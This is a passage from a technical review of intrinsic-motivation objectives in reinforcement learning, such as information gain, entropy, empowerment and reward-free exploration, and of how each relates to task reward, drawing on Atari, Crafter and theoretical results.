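However, how a designer combines the errors also matters. A policy that minimised the largest error, and was required to earn at least as much Brier reward as the average-error policy, did better than that policy in 15 classes and worse in six.

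In another test, they planned new policies with four or five steps and counted the classes in which these could reproduce the three-step histories of all six methods, with an error of at most 0.02:

| Objective | Four steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Brier reward | 6 | 10 |
| Count bonus | 3 | 5 |
| Random actions | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest average error | 4 | 14 |
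| Smallest largest error | 4 | 16 |

The new scores did best with five steps but not with four. At a stricter tolerance of 0.01, the average-error version only tied with the Brier reward at five steps. The scores were also designed for this kind of test, since they minimise errors in reproducing three-step histories.

Policies chosen under different objectives mostly collected different evidence, and few of these differences mean that one policy learned more than another. The researchers made 88 direct comparisons between policies that their scores selected and policies with the highest or nearly the highest Brier reward. In 84 of them, neither policy could reproduce the other's history, and in the other four the two were equivalent.

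Viteri and colleagues don't claim that their scores are better in general. They designed the analysis after looking at these cases, gave the planner the exact rules of every world, and didn't match the amount of computation. In an earlier benchmark, which tested how well an agent could answer yes-or-no questions about which world was real, their score tied with the Brier reward in five classes and lost in the other five. The theorems have computer-checked proofs, but these can't confirm that a formula matches the method other researchers published.

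### Knowledge-seeking agents

Researchers knew about the attraction to noise long before the alarm example. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world. The agent seeks entropy, so it prefers observations it can't predict.

Seeking entropy works in a deterministic world. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that it is then the same as seeking information, because the agent can be unsure of an observation only if it is unsure which world it is in. In a noisy world the two differ, because entropy also counts noise, such as the coin toss on the alarm machine's display. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains that noise distracts an entropy-seeking agent from working out which world it is in.

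Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) solved this in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by rewarding only information gain. They prove that their agent, KL-KSA, doesn't treat noise as information, avoids traps it can't escape, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It can work with any countable set of possible worlds. Its most general version considers every computable world, including noisy ones, and starts with a prior that favours simple worlds. No computer can calculate that prior exactly, so this version is a theoretical ideal rather than a practical design.

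The guarantee about untaken actions is compatible with the four-bit example, in which an agent can maximise a reward for changing its beliefs and never learn the last bit. Orseau and colleagues also studied the absolute and Hellinger rewards, but their guarantee covers only the actions that remain possible from the agent's current position. Once the agent has chosen to learn three bits slowly, no action can reveal the fourth, so not knowing it cannot make the agent mispredict the consequences of its actions. The criterion of Viteri and colleagues is applied from the start, so it includes opportunities that the agent has already lost.

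The two approaches also require different kinds of accuracy. Orseau and colleagues require the agent's predictions to become accurate in whichever world is real, but set no common deadline for all worlds. A playing agent's predictions about the alarm meet this standard, because the agent either hears the ring or becomes ever more confident that none is coming. They fail the stricter criterion, which sets such a deadline, because no finite wait is long enough for every possible delay. The guarantee for KL-KSA also depends on assumptions about the prior and the horizon, and on the existence of an optimal policy.

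### Exploring before the reward is known

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, judge exploration by what the agent can do with the data it collects. The agent first explores without reward. It then stops interacting with the world, receives a reward function, and must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The same data must work for any number of reward functions, even if an adversary designs them.

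Their algorithm has four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, give the agent a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and use an existing learning method to find policies that get there. On arrival, these policies choose actions uniformly at random.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection and record what happens.
3. Estimate from the records how likely each action is to lead to each state.
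4. When someone supplies a reward function, plan with these estimates.

Suppose that the world has S states and A actions, and that each episode lasts H steps. Ignoring constants, logarithms and smaller terms, the number of exploration episodes that the algorithm needs is at most

H⁵S²A / ε²

Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed in general with fewer than about S²AH²/ε² episodes. An agent that knows its reward from the start needs only about SAH²/ε². Preparing for every reward therefore takes roughly S times as many episodes, or about 100 times as many in a building with 100 states. Halving ε quadruples both numbers.

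The agent doesn't have to visit states that are almost impossible to reach. If even the best policy reaches a state only once in a million episodes, that state can hardly affect the expected total reward, because every reward lies between 0 and 1. If one rare state could be a million times worse than an ordinary setback, rescaling the rewards to fit this range would make all the other differences in reward tiny. The agent would then need a much smaller ε and many more episodes.

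Jin and colleagues note that a policy with the highest possible state entropy can cover the world about as well as their own policies. But visiting every state is not enough in the earlier example, where an entropy-maximising agent never takes the action, available at the start, that would test the unknown bit. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues avoids this problem by trying random actions in each state it targets. It also returns to the start after every episode, so if a choice closes off some evidence in one episode, the agent can still collect it in the next. On the alarm machine, such an agent could play in one episode and inspect in the next.

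These restarts are an important assumption, because a robot that breaks a vase can't go back to before it broke. The theorem also requires a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) extends the approach to worlds with a linear structure, where the agent doesn't need a separate table entry for each state. Chen, Mei and Bai (2022), in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients*, propose a measure of how hard a class of worlds is to explore without a reward. They show that a suitable bound on this measure is necessary and sufficient for learning efficiently, provided that the agent's set of candidate models includes the true one.

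### Information for a particular preference

None of these results identifies the information that serves a given preference. An observation can be informative without affecting what the agent should do, as with the answer about waiting or carrying. The reproduction criterion doesn't help, because if the delivery robot has time to check the lift or the basement door but not both, neither check dominates the other by that criterion, even when all the parcels are for the upper floors.

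Reward-free exploration avoids the choice by collecting enough data for every preference, which increases the data needed by the extra factor of S. An agent with less time needs at least some idea of what it will later prefer to decide what to leave out. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) starts with a known reward instead. It bounds how much reward an agent loses compared with the best Bayesian policy, and uses this bound to show that adding information gain to the reward can close the gap between a naive policy and the best one.

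## How the objectives relate to task performance

An agent can gather a lot of information and still do badly at the task someone wants done. To find out how an objective relates to a task, one can ask:

- Do agents that score high on the objective also score high on the task?
- Does an agent that maximises only the objective solve the task?
- Does an agent that already receives a reward earn more of it when a designer adds the objective?

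An objective can correlate with task performance among agents built for the task, yet fail to produce that performance when it is an agent's only objective. For example, delivery robots that see more of a building may deliver more parcels, but a robot built only to see the building may deliver none.

### Scoring recorded behaviour

In *Evaluating Agents without Rewards*, Matusch, Ba and Hafner (2020) calculated the objectives from recordings of agents, rather than training a new agent to maximise each objective, as is usually done. The recordings cover seven agents in three Atari games (Breakout, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge) and five of those agents in a Minecraft task that rewards collecting wood, for a total of 2.1 billion steps.

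One agent did nothing, one acted at random, and one, called PPO, learned from the game's reward alone. The other four each used one of two curiosity bonuses, with or without the game's reward. The ICM bonus is high when a learned model fails to predict the features of the next image. The RND bonus is high when a trained network fails to copy the output of a fixed random network, which happens mostly with unfamiliar images.

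The researchers shrank every image to 8 by 8 pixels with four levels of brightness and counted how often each action led from one image to another. From these counts they calculated three objectives:

- Input entropy measures how varied the agent's images were.
- Information gain measures how much the record reveals about which image follows each action.
- Empowerment here is effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions the agent took and the next image, given the current one.

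The table shows how each objective correlates with task reward. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Input entropy | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 pairs of agent and game | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Breakout | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Seaquest | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
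| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 |

The paper's main figures, in the top row, combine all the games. They are close to the average of the four games but are not a good summary of any one of them. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must find keys and open doors in a long sequence of precise moves, information gain and empowerment have almost no relationship with reward.

Each of the lower rows is based on only five or seven agents, including one that did nothing and came last on nearly every measure. Without this idle agent, the published values give a strong correlation between entropy and reward only in Breakout (0.85). The correlations are −0.13 in Seaquest, −0.12 in Montezuma's Revenge and −0.17 in Minecraft. The original Minecraft correlation was 0.98, but the other four agents earned almost identical rewards, so it mostly reflected the difference between doing something and doing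 nothing.

The information-gain figures also depend on whether the formula counts repeated transitions. Over 80% of the recorded combinations of image and action led to a single next image, so Matusch and colleagues counted each transition only once. With the usual Dirichlet counts, which include repeats, the overall correlation with reward is −0.44 instead of 0.49.

All three objectives correlated more strongly with similarity to human play than with task reward. Their overall correlations with human similarity were 0.89 for entropy, 0.79 for information gain and 0.66 for empowerment, while task reward had a correlation of 0.67. Similarity is the number of different images that appear in both the agent's and the humans' records, divided by the number that appear in either. The researchers conclude that entropy and information gain may be better guides than reward for building agents that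 behave like people.

Some of this agreement may come from the similarity measure, because an agent that sees only a few images has low entropy and also shares few images with anyone else. With a different measure, the correlation with entropy falls to 0.77. The researchers also didn't know what instructions the human players had received.

### Adults, children and agents in an open world

*Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du et al., 2025) studied adults and children playing Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. Participants played for up to 20 minutes, were given no goal and saw no score. The analysis covered 24 adults and 26 of the 51 children recruited. It left out children under eight, who found the game too hard, and anyone who didn't finish an episode.

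The researchers scored exploration by how many achievements a player unlocked, how broad and deep these were, and how much of the map the player visited. Entropy and empowerment correlated with the achievement scores of both adults and children, but information gain did not correlate with them consistently. The researchers attribute this to players being able to gain a lot of information by trying many actions in every state, even though most of these actions have no effect.

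Information gain can favor trying new actions over repeating a useful one. After N tries of an action in a given state, the player has gained a total of ln(1+N) nats from it. A player who stands in front of a tree and tries five different actions, once each, gains 0.693 nats per try. A player who uses the wood-cutting action five times averages only 0.358 nats per try, but collects wood to build with.

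This result seems to conflict with the Atari study, where entropy and information gain had a correlation of 0.95. The difference may come partly from whether each measure was summed or averaged. All the agents in an Atari game played for the same number of frames, so using total or average information made no difference. The people in Crafter played between 5 and 28 episodes, and Lidayan and colleagues averaged information gain over a player's transitions but summed empowerment over all the states. Someone who plays for longer keeps adding to total empowerment, while their average information gain falls as new experiences run out.

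The definition of a state also favours entropy and empowerment. A state includes the player's inventory, so each new tool or material creates a new state. Progress therefore raises entropy and increases the number of states over which empowerment is summed, whatever the player's motives. The correlations are good evidence that the two measures rise with progress, but weaker evidence that people were seeking either of them.

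For both people and agents, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. The researchers suggest that an agent could maximize entropy early and empowerment later, when it has seen most states but still has more to learn about controlling them. They didn't train an agent this way.

### Maximising an objective without a reward

The Crafter study included agents trained on other intrinsic objectives, with 13 training runs for each type. APT maximises an estimate of state entropy, and NovelD gives a large reward for crossing from familiar states into new ones. A third type received a hand-written reward for unlocking achievements and staying healthy. It beat the other two on most exploration scores, partly because its reward closely resembled those scores. The study included it to show the best case.

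More surprisingly, APT also had lower entropy than the agent trained on reward. APT measures entropy in a learned representation of the game, while the researchers measured it over states they defined by hand. An agent can therefore do well on its own estimate of a quantity but badly on a different estimate of it.

The Atari recordings allow a similar comparison. The table gives the rewards that Matusch and colleagues published for each agent:

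| | Random | ICM only | RND only | Reward only (PPO) | ICM and reward | RND and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.007 | 0.070 | 0.079 | 0.058 | 0.130 | 0.074 |
| Seaquest | 0.155 | 0.179 | 0.142 | 0.764 | 1.738 | 1.099 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.0003 | 1.062 | 4.237 |

In Breakout, both agents that used curiosity alone, ICM and RND, earned more than the agent trained on reward alone. The player scores by breaking blocks with a ball, and each broken block changes the picture, so an agent that seeks new images also scores points. In Seaquest, seeking new images doesn't lead to points in this way, and curiosity alone did about as well as random play. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND alone earned about 5% of what it earned when combined with the reward, and ICM alone earned nothing.

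Curiosity can solve a task by coincidence if the task requires what the agent finds interesting. The researchers warn that reward earned this way is a poor test in worlds with many possible tasks.

### Learning first and getting a reward later

A fairer test is whether reward-free learning prepares an agent for a task it receives later. In the usual procedure, described in *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), the agent first interacts with its world for M steps without a reward. It then receives a reward function and has N steps to solve the task, where N is much smaller than M. These methods usually pass on a trained policy, which researchers evaluate by experiment, whereas the reward-free exploration of Jin and colleagues guarantees data good enough for any reward.

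*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) trains an initial policy to maximise a discounted form of empowerment and reports faster learning on various later tasks.

However, a policy can forget where it has been. A bonus for novelty fades as places become familiar, so the agent stops going there. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, point out that an agent may discover many states during training and still end up with a policy that stays in a small area. Their method, ROVER, looks for one fixed policy that spreads its visits widely. In a world with a finite number of states, it minimises

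Σ d(s)²

where d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. This is the chance that two randomly chosen moments find the agent in the same state. A robot that divides its time equally among four rooms scores 0.25, while one that spends 70% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others scores 0.52.

ROVER estimates these shares with a learned world model. Where the agent has no data, the model's predictions are close to zero, which the formula would treat as a very low score. ROVER therefore assigns the unknown part of each forecast to an artificial "sink" state with a fixed penalty. In a demonstration where the model kept only its latest batch of data, an agent without the sink moved back and forth among the first few rooms. With the sink, it reached new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

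Pratticò and colleagues report that ROVER covered its environments more evenly than standard reward-free methods and gave agents a better start on later tasks. These were navigation tasks with sparse rewards, which suit the method well because an agent that already visits the whole environment will soon find a reward placed in it. An agent that had to learn a precise sequence of actions might benefit less.

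Reward-free training still depends on the designer. In one such method, the agent sets its own goals, but the designer chooses which features of a state count as a goal. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) acknowledges that this choice builds in a bias about which behaviours are worth mastering and affects how well the agent does on later tasks.

### Adding an objective to a reward

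When the agent does receive a reward, the designer can add an intrinsic objective as a bonus. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total as

external reward + η × bonus

where η is a weight that the designer can reduce over time.

The last three columns of the Atari table show how large the gains can be. In Montezuma's Revenge, the PPO agent, trained on reward alone, did no better than random play because it almost never found a reward. The agents with a bonus explored far enough to find some. In Seaquest, where rewards are common, both bonuses still raised the score, and ICM more than doubled it. In Breakout, RND earned slightly less with the reward than without it. The PPO agent used different code from the curiosity agents, so the bonus may not explain all of the differences. Matusch and colleagues also cite a comparison of four bonuses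 by Taiga and colleagues, which found that the benefits vary by game.

ICM and RND give agents a bonus for prediction errors, but mutual information can also serve as a bonus, as it did for the MUSIC robot arm. *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2022) added empowerment to the reward of simulated robots that saw through a camera while unrelated videos played in the background. The robots earned up to 20% more reward than competing methods after a million steps, and learned 30% more efficiently over the first 100,000.

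The agents used the empowerment term both to choose actions and to decide what to remember from each image. A robot's actions affect its own joints but not the background videos, so the term helps it ignore the videos. Some of the gain may therefore come from better perception instead of better exploration.

*Learn A Flexible Exploration Model for Parameterized Action Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the agent picks both an action and its settings, such as a kick and its power. The researchers added a term for the mutual information between states and actions, and report faster learning and better final performance than other methods on six benchmarks. But they also smoothed the reward and changed how the world model learns, so the results don't show how much the information term contributed.

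Fewer studies compare different types of bonus. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists earlier experimental studies and notes that several left out skill learning.

A bonus can also do harm by changing the agent's goal. Suppose the delivery robot can take a detour past a busy street, which lowers its score by 0.2 points per trip but always adds 0.5 nats of entropy to what it sees. If η is above 0.4, the robot takes the detour on every trip for as long as the bonus lasts. Unlike information gain, this bonus doesn't fade as the robot learns. Reducing η to zero eventually solves the problem, but the robot may then stop exploring too early.

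Some bonuses don't change which policy is best. For example, the designer can give each state a number, called its potential, and make the bonus for each move the change in potential. The bonuses then add up to zero when an agent leaves a state and returns to it, so it gains nothing by going in circles. With discounting, the formula needs a small adjustment.

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that NovelD and another popular bonus, E3B, don't have this form and may change which policy is best. E3B compares each observation only with earlier ones from the same episode, so an agent can earn the bonus for crossing the same building in every episode, even after it has learned the way.

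### Do information seekers earn more reward?

Some supporters of active inference claim that agents that seek information end up with more reward than agents that pursue only reward. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, argues that the information term leads to better exploration and therefore to better performance. He limits this claim mainly to tasks with sparse rewards, because random exploration is enough to learn a good policy when rewards are frequent.

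Millidge's experiments gave mixed results. An active inference agent eventually did better than two standard methods at balancing a pole on a cart, and consistently did better at another control task. A simple reinforcement learning method beat it by a wide margin at landing a simulated spacecraft, for reasons Millidge calls unclear. The agents differed in more than information seeking, so these results can't be attributed to that alone.

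*Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) reports strong performance with a related objective on several difficult benchmarks, whether rewards were sparse, frequent or absent.

*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) gives an example in which an agent makes two moves. On the first move, every location has an expected reward of $0, but leaving the middle location shows the agent where to find the reward. An agent that considers only expected reward has no reason to prefer any location, so it picks at random and stays in the middle a quarter of the time. An agent that also values information always leaves. Based on the example's figures, the first agent earns an average of $750 and the second earns $1,000.

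But the reward-seeking agent does worse only because it judges each move separately. If it planned both moves together, it would leave for the money alone, because leaving leads to an average of $1,000 and staying to an average of $0. The information term makes up for this short-sightedness. That may be useful when planning far ahead takes too much computation.

Given the same starting beliefs, no agent can get more reward on average than one that maximises expected reward over the whole task. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* shows that if the agent knows how actions change states, and the scale factor β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. The other terms, including the information term, then only break ties between equally rewarding sequences.

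The claim is therefore plausible for agents that plan only a short way ahead, or that learn from rewards they rarely find. It doesn't hold against an ideal planner. Seeking information also isn't unique to active inference. In simulations described in *Active inference*, an active inference agent whose reward had been removed explored much like a reinforcement learner that tracks its own uncertainty.

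Too much weight on information can also cost reward, as it did for the agent in Kouw's experiments that kept probing a gate.

### Why a correlation can disappear under optimisation

The recordings of existing agents can't show what would happen if a new agent maximised one of the objectives. Suppose that five delivery robots visit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms an hour, and each delivers as many parcels as it visits rooms. The correlation between rooms visited and parcels delivered is 1. A sixth robot, built to maximise the number of rooms it visits, visits 20 an hour but delivers nothing because it never stops to pick up a parcel. With this robot included, the correlation is −0.49.

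The first five robots visited rooms because they had parcels to deliver. Similarly, scoring points in Breakout leads an agent to see more images, so higher reward may have caused higher entropy in the recordings rather than the reverse. An agent that maximises entropy can look for ways to raise it other than scoring points.

In the Minecraft recordings, the agent that acted at random had the highest input entropy and information gain. Matusch and colleagues suggest that swinging the camera around produces many different images, and that grouping images by meaning would lower this agent's information gain score. Training an agent to maximise input entropy would reward the same behaviour.

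Prediction error can fail in a similar way. Ordinary agents that meet more surprises may also learn more, but an agent that exactly maximises prediction error chooses the less informative mode of the alarm machine that Viteri and colleagues describe. A set of recorded agents is unlikely to include such an agent.

The empowerment scores have a different problem, because they measure effective empowerment, not the potential empowerment a maximiser might look for. In Breakout, the random agent scored highest because almost every action moves the paddle. This result is little help in predicting where an empowerment-maximising agent would go.

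Recorded behaviour is still useful for choosing which objectives to test, because one set of recordings can be used to evaluate many objectives. An objective that doesn't rise with task reward even among ordinary agents, as in Montezuma's Revenge, is a doubtful substitute for that reward. Even when an objective does rise with task reward, it needs to be tested with an agent that maximises it.

### Losing a way to set the task

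Designers also use rewards to specify what they want from an agent. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025) argue in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* that skills discovered without human input are often unsafe or impractical. They give the example of a humanoid robot that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back. A skill-discovery objective has no term for whether this is sensible.

The researchers show a person pairs of clips, learn a reward from the person's choices, and add it to the skill-discovery reward. A weight α balances the two rewards, and a higher α produces skills that suit the person better but vary less. They keep α at zero early in training, when the agent's behaviour is too limited for comparisons to be informative. In a simulated room with hazards, the resulting skills covered the safe areas well and avoided the dangerous ones. In most tests, a program with access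 to the true reward made the choices, but the researchers also tried real human feedback.

Pepper has no such input, and Sajid and colleagues consider the loss of this "communication channel" a limitation of their method. They say that using Pepper where control matters would require establishing precise preferences under supervision. A designer could still influence a Pepper agent by choosing what it experiences, but the wall-watching agents in TileWorld suggest this is an unreliable way to give instructions.
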